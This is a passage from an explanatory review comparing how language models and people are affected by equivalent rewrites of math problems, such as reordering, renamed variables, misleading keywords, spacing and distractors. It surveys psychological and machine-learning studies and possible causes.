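A model's internal representations can also depend on the order of a problem's statements even when the model solves the problem. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for values such as G(F(3)), which is −2. Each list also contained rules not needed for the answer. Every problem appeared with its rules in 50 different orders, all with the same answer.

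Tao measured how clearly the order showed up in the numbers that a model computes while it reads the prompt. The method has three steps:

1. Average these numbers over all problems that share an order.
2. Measure how far apart the averages for different orders are.
3. Divide by the variation among problems with the same order.

A high ratio means the model represents the orders distinctly. More accurate models had higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao adjusted for model size (p = 0.078).

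A model can therefore do well on reordered problems while retaining information about their order, but the study does not show that this information helps. The ratio may partly reflect the positions of numbers and symbols in the text, which a more capable model could track more precisely without using those positions to solve the problem.

Developers can also train a model to depend less on order by adding logically equivalent orderings to the training data, as in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025). According to Tao, this improves reasoning.

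## Are people sensitive to the same things?

Several changes in surface form that affect language models also affect people. Misleading keywords and certain variable names cause errors among schoolchildren, and unusual spacing causes errors among university students. Some of these errors are typical of weaker solvers, but experts also rely on surface form because familiar notation saves them effort. Few studies compare people with models directly. The closest comparison, from 2024, found that models show two of three biases known in children.

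### Letters that stand for words

Variable names that describe the quantities hardly lowered models' scores in PutnamGAP, but a letter that hints at a word can hurt pupils' performance. In *A is for apple* (Asquith, McNeil and colleagues, 2010), 322 middle-school pupils interpreted expressions such as 4c + 3b in a story problem. The pupils were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw c for the price of a cake in dollars and b for the price of a brownie, another saw x and y, and the third saw two Greek letters.

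The expression gives the total cost of four cakes and three brownies. Pupils who saw it written with c and b, as 4c + 3b, misinterpreted it most often. They were also more likely than the others to treat the letters as labels, taking c to mean "cake" instead of the price of a cake, and 4c + 3b to mean "four cakes and three brownies". The pupils' textbooks also used such letters, but correctly, so the pupils probably did not learn the mistake from them.

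This does not contradict the PutnamGAP result. A name like "surfacearea" spells out the quantity, whereas c stands for an object's price but suggests the object itself, because it is the object's initial.

### Spacing and the order of operations

By convention, multiplication comes before addition, however much space the writer leaves between the symbols. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether spacing affects how people apply this rule. They showed 51 undergraduates equations such as

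a + b * c + d = a + c * b + d

and asked whether the two sides are always equal. Here they are, since b * c = c * b. Someone who wrongly added first would compare (a + b)(c + d) with (a + c)(b + d) and say no. For other equations, such as a + b * c + d = d + c * b + a, both methods lead to the same verdict.

Each student judged 240 equations, some with the multiplied letters close together and others with the added letters close together, as in "a+b * c+d". The table shows the percentage of correct judgments for the 44 students who scored at least 60 percent with neutral spacing. The second row follows from the differences the researchers report.

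| Letters close together | Order of operations matters | Order of operations does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Added | 55 | 93 |

The misleading spacing seems to have made the students group the wrong letters in almost half the cases. Their score of 55 percent is close to what guessing would give, but they were not guessing, or they would also have done badly on the equations in the last column.

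Forty-three of the 44 students did better with the helpful spacing when the order of operations mattered. The instructions had reminded them of the rule, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. The gap shrank during the experiment but was still 14 points at the end, so the students were not simply choosing to trust the spacing.

Spacing is usually a reliable cue that helps readers. People tend to leave less space around multiplication signs than around plus signs, and many typesetting programs do the same. The experiment broke this pattern.

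In another version, Landy and Goldstone kept the spacing fixed and changed the variable names. In a + p * q + z, the multiplied letters are neighbours in the alphabet, while in r + s * b + c the added letters are. When the order of operations mattered, 36 of 65 students did better with the first kind, 14 did better with the second, and 15 did equally well with both. The effect was much smaller than that of spacing, but it is still the closest human counterpart to variable renaming, because neither set of letters gives any information about the quantities.

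### An equals sign that means "work it out"

Children see the equals sign mostly in problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = ?, where it comes just before the answer, so they can easily take it as an instruction to calculate. This reading fails on 3 + 4 = 5 + ?, where the missing number is 2 but a child may write 7 or 12. According to Landy and Goldstone, experiments by Nicole McNeil and Martha Alibali found that the similarity between these two forms affects how well pupils understand the second.

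The habit also leads children to write chains such as 5 + 3 = 8 × 2 = 16. The final number is the one they wanted, but they have written that 5 + 3 equals 16.

Adults do not lose this view of equations completely. In *Continuity in Representation Between Children and Adults*, McNeil, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found that solving arithmetic problems made undergraduates less accurate on later algebra problems. Their explanation is that arithmetic brings back the idea of an equation as a calculation to carry out. However, the effect came from what the students had just been doing, not from rewriting the algebra problems.

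### Keywords that suggest the wrong operation

Here is a problem of a kind that psychologists often use:

> At Edah, a box of candles costs 3 euros. At Spar, a box costs 2 euros more than at Edah. How much do 6 boxes cost at Spar?

The answer is 6 × (3 + 2) = 30 euros. An equivalent version replaces the second sentence with "This is 2 euros less than at Spar." The answer is still 30, but the word "less" suggests subtraction, and a solver who subtracts gets 6 × (3 − 2) = 6. Psychologists call this version inconsistent because the keyword conflicts with the operation the problem requires.

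Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, compared undergraduates who made errors on inconsistent problems with others who did not. One experiment tracked where the students looked while reading, and another tested how well they remembered the meaning and the exact wording. Both supported the view that unsuccessful solvers tend to pick out the numbers and keywords and calculate from those, while successful solvers first build a mental model of the situation and work from that.

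The shortcut survives partly because it usually works. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) points out that it often succeeds on standard school problems, which need only a straightforward operation on the given numbers. A well-known error with equations may have a similar origin. Many people turn "there are six times as many students as professors" into 6S = P instead of S = 6P. The wrong equation follows the order of the words but means that there are six times as many professors as students.

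The same child can use both strategies. In *The consistency effect depends on markedness*, Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009) gave problems like the one about candles to 60 Dutch children aged 10 to 12. They then compared the 20 children who made the fewest errors with the 20 who made the most. The less successful group made more errors on inconsistent problems only if the keyword was "less than". If it was "more than", they made no more errors than usual but looked back longer and more often at the important parts of the text, so they apparently noticed the difficulty and worked through it.

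The more successful children showed no such dependence on the keyword. But the researchers had grouped the children by their errors on these problems, so the successful group made few errors by definition and could hardly show a large effect on accuracy.

### Children who remember the pizzeria

Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, followed 33 Italian children through the fourth and fifth grades. Fifteen were poor at word problems and 18 were good, but the two groups had similar vocabulary scores. After hearing each of 12 problems, the children tried to recall the relevant information. They then solved the problems from a written copy.

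In one problem, four good friends go to a pizzeria, where each has a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500 lire. The children had to find the bill (44,000 lire) and the change from a 50,000-lire note (6,000 lire). The friendship and the pizzeria counted as irrelevant details.

| Average per child | Poor solvers | Good solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant details recalled | 30.1 | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant details recalled | 9.0 | 5.2 |
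| Problems solved, out of 12 | 2.5 | 8.8 |

Poor solvers remembered less of the relevant information and more of the irrelevant information. This might have been because they could not tell the two apart, so the researchers later asked the children to underline the relevant parts of new written problems. Poor solvers underlined 95 percent of the relevant information and 31 percent of the irrelevant information, compared with 99 and 21 percent for good solvers. The difference for irrelevant information was not statistically significant. Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that poor solvers can mostly recognise irrelevant details but have trouble keeping them out of working memory, the small store that people use while thinking. With so few children, though, the underlining test could have missed a real difference. The researchers also suggest that poor solvers may hold the relevant facts less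 firmly in memory.

This is only loosely comparable to the distractor tests on models. The irrelevant details were ordinary parts of the story, and the researchers did not measure whether removing them would have helped. The pizza problem has no detail like the remark about five small kiwis in GSM-NoOp, which seems to call for a subtraction.

### What experts gain from notation

Surface form also helps skilled readers of mathematics. *The Design of Mathematical Language* (Avigad, 2021) describes mathematical language as a tool that people have shaped to present information when the reader needs it and keep it out of the way when it would distract.

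One of his examples is the way authors introduce a letter by saying what sort of thing it stands for, as in "Let p and q be odd primes". Knowing the sort helps a reader interpret ambiguous notation such as xy, judge whether an expression like 1/x makes sense, and choose what to try next.

The letters in such sentences are usually conventional too. Mathematicians often write p for a prime and n for a whole number, which helps readers remember what each letter stands for. Avigad uses a small theorem that follows this custom: if p is prime, n > 0 and p divides n, then n ≥ 2. Swapping the two letters gives an equivalent theorem: if n is prime, p > 0 and n divides p, then p ≥ 2. But a reader who returns to the swapped version after a page of other work may well assume that p is the prime.

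In *Knowledge of Mathematical Symbols Goes Beyond Numbers*, Douglas, Headley and colleagues call the knowledge of symbols and of the conventions for combining them "mathematical orthography". They give the example f(x) = x²(2x + 15). The first pair of brackets shows that f is a function of x, while the second shows a multiplication. The letter f helps a reader tell the difference. If the function were called a instead, a(x) would look like a product until the reader worked out otherwise.

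### Which effects fade with skill?

A model's error is still an error when people make it too. Six boxes of candles at Spar cost 30 euros, so a child who answers 6 is wrong, though for an understandable reason. Teachers want pupils to outgrow both treating c as a cake and answering from keywords, and successful solvers mostly avoid the keyword mistake.

As solvers gain skill, the effect on accuracy fades sooner than the effect on time, so they may still need extra effort. In earlier experiments that van der Schoot and colleagues review, people took longer over inconsistent problems, and even students with high accuracy took longer when the keyword was "less than".

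Mathematicians also have preferences about surface form. The participants in Mirin's interviews objected to many equations written in an unusual order, although they understood them. Unlike a child who reads the equals sign as an instruction, they know that a reversed equation is equally true and object only to how it reads.

The spacing effect is harder to classify. The students in that experiment knew the rule and still made many errors, so knowing basic algebra is not enough to remove the effect. Landy and Goldstone did not test mathematicians, who might do much better. None of these experiments followed the same people from beginner to expert, so the evidence for which effects people outgrow comes from comparing different groups.

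For models, it therefore matters what else changes when the surface form does. A model resembles a weak solver if a keyword makes it fail a problem it would otherwise solve, and is more like the mathematicians if it solves both versions but writes its solutions differently.

### Do models share the biases of children?

In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested models for three biases that psychologists had found in children. The table gives simple examples of these biases. In the first two rows, Alice starts with 5 apples.

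| Feature | Easier for children | Harder for children |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. How many does Bob have? | Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. How many does Bob have? |
| Situation | Alice gives Bob 3 apples. How many does Alice have? | Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice. How many does Bob have? |
| Carrying or borrowing | 25 − 3 | 22 − 3 |

Only the keyword test uses equivalent rewrites. The second test keeps the arithmetic but changes the story, and the third changes the numbers.

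For each test, a program generated 500 pairs of new problems, most of them longer than these examples. The researchers tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They asked 11 to answer immediately and all 12 to work step by step, which made 23 comparisons per test. The table shows accuracy with step-by-step working for five of the models.

| Model | Keyword fits | Keyword conflicts | Transfer | Comparison | No carrying | Carrying |
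|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 67.0 | 28.6 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 82.8 | 61.4 | 99.0 | 76.2 | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 85.4 | 71.6 | 98.2 | 83.8 | 97.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2 | 87.8 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4 | 72.4 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Conflicting keywords lowered accuracy in all 23 cases, and the drop was statistically significant in 20. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, lost 18 points. These drops show brittleness, since both versions of a problem state the same facts and have the same answer. Models also did significantly better on transfer problems than on comparison problems in 21 of 23 cases. The version of Mistral 7B without instruction training did better on comparison problems when it worked step by step.

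The carrying test showed no consistent effect, and Opedal and colleagues count only one significant result in 23. But the four smallest Llama 2 models each lost 5 to 7 points on problems with carrying when they had to answer immediately, while none of the larger models lost more than 2 points. Small models may therefore have some difficulty with carrying when they show no working, though probably not for the same reason as children, who have to hold the carried digit in working memory.

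Working step by step raised most models' accuracy on the word problems but usually also widened the keyword gap. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the gap grew from 5 points to 38, partly because the model solved only 16 percent of the easier problems when it answered immediately, which limited how large the gap could be. Telling the models to think like a schoolchild made no substantial difference.

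No children took these tests, so the results show whether each effect exists in models, but not whether it is as large as in children. The researchers also obtained the eight problem pairs that Hegarty and colleagues had used with undergraduates. Working step by step, GPT-4 Turbo solved six of the eight consistent problems and five of the inconsistent ones. The tuned Mixtral model solved all eight consistent problems and five of the inconsistent ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, but eight pairs are only enough to detect a very large effect.

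Opedal and colleagues think the models most likely learned the two biases from text that people wrote. They could not inspect the training data, but they searched three public collections of word problems. Among the relevant comparison problems, 15 had a keyword that matched the operation and only 3 had one that conflicted with it. Transfer problems also far outnumbered comparison problems.

### Other comparisons of people and models

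Models also resemble people only partly outside school mathematics. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) studied syllogisms, arguments from two simple premises. Within Google's PaLM 2 family, larger models reasoned more logically than smaller ones and more logically than people. But even the largest were sensitive, as people are, to the order of the variables, which should not matter.

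Models can also fail on the same problems as people but make different mistakes. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes tests of older models on twelve tasks that psychologists had designed to expose flaws in human reasoning. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the kind that people give. GPT-3.5 gave answers with a human-like bias most often, but only 21.7 percent of the time.

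Sometimes the same change even has opposite effects. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports an experiment with problems in which the number of people working together affects the output. The modified versions had people walking together instead, so the number of people no longer mattered. If five friends need ten minutes to walk to the station, ten friends also need ten minutes. People found the modified problems easier, while the models did much worse. In 52.8 percent of their wrong answers, the models had used the method for the original problem. They responded too little to a change in the mathematics, which is a different failure from sensitivity to an equivalent rewrite.

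No one appears to have tested people and recent models on the same mathematics problems with distractors or renamed variables, but a broader comparison suggests that the results could differ. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder) compared more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks about cause and effect. Most models followed the stated rules more closely than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. If people read word problems in the same way, they might be more likely than models to assume that the small kiwis in a counting problem should be left out of the total.

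## Why do models respond to surface form?

Language models learn to predict text, and they are usually more accurate when a problem and its solution resemble text that was common in training. This explanation of their sensitivity to surface form has the most evidence, though much of that evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. Other causes are that a model stores separate numbers for each variable name, that some of its answers are nearly a matter of chance, and that training it to reason gives it habits of style that affect how well it reasons.

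### Likely and unlikely text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is known as autoregression. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the answer is a probable string of text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly without step-by-step working. In nearly all the tasks, a simple rule gives the answer, so probability should not affect accuracy.

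One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding moves each letter back 13 places, so "Fgnl" becomes "Stay". The same method works for any shift and any message.

GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of ordinary sentences when each letter was shifted 1 place along the alphabet and 76 percent when the shift was 3, but only 2 percent when it was 2. The shifts 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored below 3 percent with every shift except 1, 3 and 13.

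The message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of sentences with odd, shuffled words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In one example, "Naanguba" stands for the made-up name Annathon, but GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth". Suppose the model's imperfect grasp of the cipher makes "Naanguba" 10 times as likely to come from Annathon as from Annabeth, while Annabeth is 50 times as common in ordinary text. Annabeth is then 5 times as likely overall. If the model had mastered the cipher, P(input | output) would be zero for Annabeth, and it would not matter how common the name is. The argument requires only that models are somewhat unsure of the answer, not that they perform this calculation.

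The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of tasks that are about equally complex.

| Task | More common version | Accuracy | Less common version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Apply a function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33 | (7/5)x + 31 | 0 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80 | Reverse alphabetical | 32 |
| Sort numbers | Descending | 80 | Ascending | 82 |

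The last row is a useful check because the two ways of sorting numbers appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 did about equally well on them. For the function (9/5)x + 32, accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Accuracy also rose when the prompt opened with an uninformative sentence, which said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input.

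Notation had a similar effect. When GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers, its accuracy was 46 percent with the numbers written as digits, 39 percent with them written as words and 17 percent with them written as words in alternating capitals.

The probability of the question usually mattered much less than the probability of the answer, which could help explain why renaming variables has only a modest effect. But a solution also has to use the new names, so a name like "qzxwvtnp" makes the text of every equation in the solution less probable.

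### What changed with a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did far better than the earlier models on the rare tasks, often matching its performance on the common ones. Output probability still affected its accuracy, which on the shift cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

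Some effects of task frequency returned on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1-preview was worse at sorting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for second letters, so measuring only accuracy can miss a remaining sensitivity to task frequency.

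McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning did not remove the effect. The chain of thought is itself generated text, so likely continuations have an advantage at every step. A model may also favor lines of reasoning that lead to a plausible-looking answer.

### Are common numbers easier?

If familiarity matters, models should calculate better with common numbers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public training data. They counted how often each number appears in that data and compared the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with its accuracy on the least common tenth.

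With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems with the most common first numbers than on those with the least common. For addition, accuracy was 88 percent and the gap was 17 points. The gap disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years and the prompt had at least eight examples. That task only requires putting a zero at the end of the number, so a model that has this simple rule may not need experience with each number.

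Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gaps in accuracy. Common numbers are often small or round, and people find it easier to multiply by 10 than by 87. Easier arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-J also scored over 20 points higher with 24 than with 23.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues tested how well models count letters when the correct count is a common number, such as 30, and when it is a less common number just above or below it, such as 29. Counting 30 letters is hardly easier than counting 29, but accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. The probability account predicts this pattern, because a model that favors common numbers would often guess "30".

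Some evidence also suggests that frequency does not help in general. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for common numbers in text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. But the researchers estimated frequency indirectly, and because these models don't write answers, the probability of an answer can't bias the result.

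*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) shows that a number's value can be read almost perfectly from its representation in several open models. But the remaining imprecision accounted for a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting it reduced those errors. Some apparent effects of familiarity may therefore come from how precisely a model represents each number.

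### Separating the wording from the numbers

A new version of a problem can change a model's answer because the correct result has changed or because the model reacts to something irrelevant. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, separate these with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The graph contains these routes to the model's answer:

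- **Through the correct result:** the numbers and the operation (here, addition) determine the result, which should determine the answer.
- **Directly from the numbers:** the model might favor an answer because 12 or 13 is familiar.
- **Directly from the wording:** the model might react to the trees or the phrasing.

To measure the direct routes, the researchers change the numbers or the text while keeping the correct result fixed. The table gives simple examples.

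| Change | Example | Correct result | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, same result | Mark has 10 trees and plants 15 | 25 | No |
| Numbers and result | Mark has 20 trees and plants 13 | 33 | Yes |
| Text only, same operation | Ana has 12 stamps and buys 13 | 25 | No |
| Text and operation | A shop sells 12 of its 13 pears; how many are left? | 1 | Yes |

In the first and third rows, the share of answers that change measures the direct effects of the numbers and the text. In the other two rows, it measures total effects, which also include the appropriate response to a change in the correct result. A perfect solver would have direct effects of 0 and total effects of 1.

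Models such as GPT-J changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The strongest GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, changed its answer nearly every time new numbers altered the result, but only 17 percent of the time when they did not. The text had a somewhat larger direct effect on this model's answers than the numbers did. In the third row, however, the problem's whole story changes, which is a broader change than a paraphrase.

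When problems had three numbers instead of two, the direct effect of the numbers on text-davinci-003 rose from 17 to 87 percent. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as greater brittleness. But a model that solves both versions of a problem gives the same answer to each, so text-davinci-003 can have solved both in at most 13 percent of the pairs. Much of the increase may have occurred because the three-number problems were too hard for it.

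*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that most studies of sensitivity can't easily distinguish a weakness in the operation itself from a failure in the other skills a task requires, such as handling distractors or carrying out several steps.

### A separate set of numbers for each name

Some sensitivity to names comes from the design of the models, since x and t enter a standard model as different numbers. Işık and Li argue that training on renamed examples can't fully remove this difference, and propose a design that does:

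1. Make one copy of the problem for each variable. For x + y = 10, the copies are "this + other = 10" and "other + this = 10".
2. Process every copy with the same weights.
3. Combine the copies by averaging, while keeping track of which variable each copy belongs to.

Swapping x and y only reorders the copies, so their average stays the same. Işık and Li prove that renaming the symbols in such a model's input renames them in the output and changes nothing else. On a task in temporal logic, which deals with statements about what is true at different times, their model outperformed GPT-5.2.

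The design requires identifying which tokens are variables. That is easy in formal logic but harder in ordinary text, where "a" can be a variable or an article. The design also removes any hint that a conventional name gives, such as p for a prime.

Standard models seem to learn a partial substitute. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), several studies have found that models link things to their properties by position in a list. Suppose box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. To find the fruit in box B, a model can use the fact that B is the second box to retrieve the second fruit. Such a mechanism would work equally well with other labels, which fits the small effect of many renamings, but it requires the model to keep track of the order in which the text introduces the boxes.

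Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, intervened on the internal calculations of Gemma and Llama models. They found a small group of components that updates these links when they change in a text, for example when an object is moved.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) looked for variable names in a model's internal representations. Within 30 selected dimensions, all occurrences of the same variable formed a tight cluster, whatever the surrounding code. The model can thus recognise a variable in a new context, which is necessary for keeping track of it. But the researchers chose the dimensions that best distinguished the variables, which makes clear clusters more likely. The clusters also don't show that the model processes all names alike.

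### Where does a small change derail the computation?

PutnamGAP's comparison of solutions showed that failed ones diverge from a model's earlier correct work, but not what happened inside the model. Han and colleagues looked inside Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Besides swapping people's names, they rewrote number formats in 336 GSM8K problems, for example changing "$5" to "5 dollars". They then used three main techniques on the problems where a right answer became wrong:

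- **Logit lens:** A model processes text in a series of layers. This method converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the token that the model would predict if it stopped there.
- **Activation patching:** The researchers copied internal numbers from the run on the original problem into the run on the rewritten one, a layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer returned.
- **Ablation:** They switched off one component of a layer and checked the answer again.

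| Model | Lost after name swap | Lost after format change | Restored by patching | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Format changes cause surprisingly large drops in accuracy for such small edits. Some of these drops would be due to scoring errors if the scoring program rejected correct answers such as "18 dollars".

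On problems that a model solved in only one of the two versions, its predictions for the versions first differed about two layers earlier than on other problems. However, this timing predicted individual failures poorly. Even the best measure, based on whether the difference keeps growing from layer to layer, ranked a failed case above a successful one at most 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

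Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of Mistral and Qwen are spread out, but the ablation results complicate this. In 46 of 60 cases for Llama, 21 for Mistral and 29 for Qwen, the right answer returned when the feed-forward component, which processes each token separately, was switched off in at least one layer. Removing part of a model adds no information about the problem, so many of these failures may have been near-ties between a right and a wrong answer, where almost any disturbance could change the outcome.

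The best repair for Llama fixed 27 of 222 failures by adding a correction to the model's internal numbers, based on their average difference between original and rewritten problems. Retraining layers 3 to 5 fixed 25. Directly editing weights in Qwen slightly worsened its results. The researchers note that repairs worked best where patching had worked best, but this pattern is based on only one model of each type. A random correction of the same size would show how many near-ties change back regardless of the correction's direction.

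### Changing the style of a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models generate most of the text they respond to, so the surface form of their own written reasoning could also matter. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the written reasoning of nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 competition problems that all the models had solved.

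In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N = 64. The researchers cut off a model's solution at one of five points, made one of seven changes and let the same model continue eight times. The table shows how the changes affected the length of one 14-billion-parameter model's working.

| Change | Effect on length |
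|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +1% |
| Paraphrase all the working so far | −62% |
| Insert random characters | +6% |
| Insert text from Wikipedia | +54% |
| Add a wrong step | +10% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +15% |
| Insert the start of unrelated reasoning | +22% |

The models usually recovered and got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts, even after false statements. Larger models were generally more robust, and early changes did more damage than late ones. After a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the two-digit number.

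Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, though scores remained high. The researchers link this drop to fewer expressions of doubt. About 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt in unaltered working, compared with 7 percent in the paraphrased text and 8 percent in what the models wrote next. The models continued in the more confident style and often stopped checking sooner, but two of the nine instead wrote much more after a paraphrase.

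The comparison is somewhat unfair to paraphrasing, which rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other methods changed only the latest step. To test the role of doubt, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each change on a set of logic problems. When the change came early, the share of problems that a model usually solved rose by 3 percentage points after a paraphrase and by 21 points after unrelated reasoning. The loss of doubt therefore seems to explain some, but perhaps not all, of the harm from paraphrasing.

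### Which effects should fade?

The proposed causes make different predictions about larger models, longer reasoning and human conventions.

| Cause | Larger models | Longer reasoning | Human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias toward likely text | Fades as uncertainty falls | Fades, but can affect each step | Help, because they are common |
| Little experience with some numbers or tasks | Fades with more varied training | Fades if the steps are familiar | Help, because they are common |
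| Separate numbers for each name | Can shrink, but remains possible | Can shrink, but remains possible | Help if a name usually has one role |
| Near-ties between answers | Fade on easy problems | Fade if checking settles the answer | Make no systematic difference |
| Style of reasoning | Fades if recovery improves | May matter more | Help only if the model learned that style |

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to surface form. Stolfo and colleagues found that larger LLaMA models were better at distinguishing changes that altered the result from changes that did not. But Razeghi and colleagues found a larger accuracy gap between common and rare numbers in larger models, partly because the smallest could barely multiply. Larger models also did worse when code swapped the meanings of `len` and `print`.

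Results from o1-preview on rare tasks show clearer benefits from longer reasoning. GPT-5.4's small average drop on scrambled AIME problems also suggests that strong models can handle very unlikely text. But researchers usually test models on problems the models sometimes fail, since an effect on accuracy is hard to see otherwise. As researchers move to harder problems, measured sensitivity could stay about the same even if it has almost vanished on the earlier ones.

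Near-ties alone can't explain a preference for conventional notation, because they should produce about as many gains as losses. In PutnamGAP, descriptive names led to roughly equal gains and losses, but misleading and garbled names caused a net loss, so something else must contribute.

*Variable names provide priors* suggests how past use of a name could affect a model's predictions. In one experiment, two inputs had the same value in every example, so only their names showed which role each played in a formula. Swapping the names reversed the relation the models predicted. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions gradually shifted to match the examples. In four of the five models, the names acted like a Bayesian prior, an initial expectation that evidence can override. A well-posed mathematics problem provides that evidence by defining its variables,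 which may be why even misleading names usually lower scores by only a few points.

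## Is the sensitivity a flaw or a response to human conventions?

Sensitivity to surface form is a flaw when it makes a model answer incorrectly, even if a human convention explains the mistake. It can be appropriate when it changes only how the model explains the answer. Both sides of this debate want models to answer correctly on every equivalent form of a problem. They disagree about how to interpret some of the errors and what developers might lose by training the sensitivity away.

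### The Communicative Math Hypothesis

Boguraev and colleagues named their view the Communicative Math Hypothesis. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People write mathematics for other people to read.
2. When they choose between equivalent forms, they follow conventions, and the choice conveys something about what they intend.
3. Language models learn from this writing and pick up the conventions.
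4. So some of the sensitivity that researchers report as brittleness may be a useful response to what authors convey.

The expressions 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3) illustrate the second step. The first fits a fairground that charges $9 for entry and $3 for each of x rides, while the second fits three friends who each pay x dollars for a ticket and $3 for a drink. The totals are equal, but a reader given only an expression will imagine a different situation depending on its form.

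Boguraev and colleagues list three kinds of sensitivity that might be features instead of bugs:

- **Variable names.** Mathematicians often call functions f and g, so the letters help a reader even though logic ignores them.
- **Extraneous information.** A remark that the answer does not need, or one that seems out of place, can affect how a reader interprets the rest.
- **Notation and prompt wording.** These can influence how a solver approaches a problem.

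The first two steps of the argument are well supported, since mathematicians do object to equations in an unusual order and do rely on customary letters. The third is less certain, because the experiments on equation order are consistent with it but also with a model that has only learned which strings are common. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the learned response helps someone, and a model could learn a convention perfectly and still apply it where it produces a wrong answer.

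Getting the right answer can also depend on conventions. Boguraev and colleagues show how a story can reduce to a plain calculation, 7 − 5, with the example "Seven frogs were sitting on a log. Five left. How many are there now?" But "five left" could mean that five frogs departed or that five remained. Readers choose the first meaning because under the second, the question would already contain its answer. A solver that ignored what people normally mean by such a question would have no reason to prefer 2 to 5.

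Boguraev and colleagues concede much of the case for calling the sensitivity a flaw. They accept that competent people solve problems by abstracting away from the wording, and that relying on keywords is typical of weaker solvers. They also write that future systems should keep the correctness and robustness of symbolic solvers, which language models lacked in 2024. They prefer a hybrid that works through a problem in steps a person can follow while a formal system checks the result.

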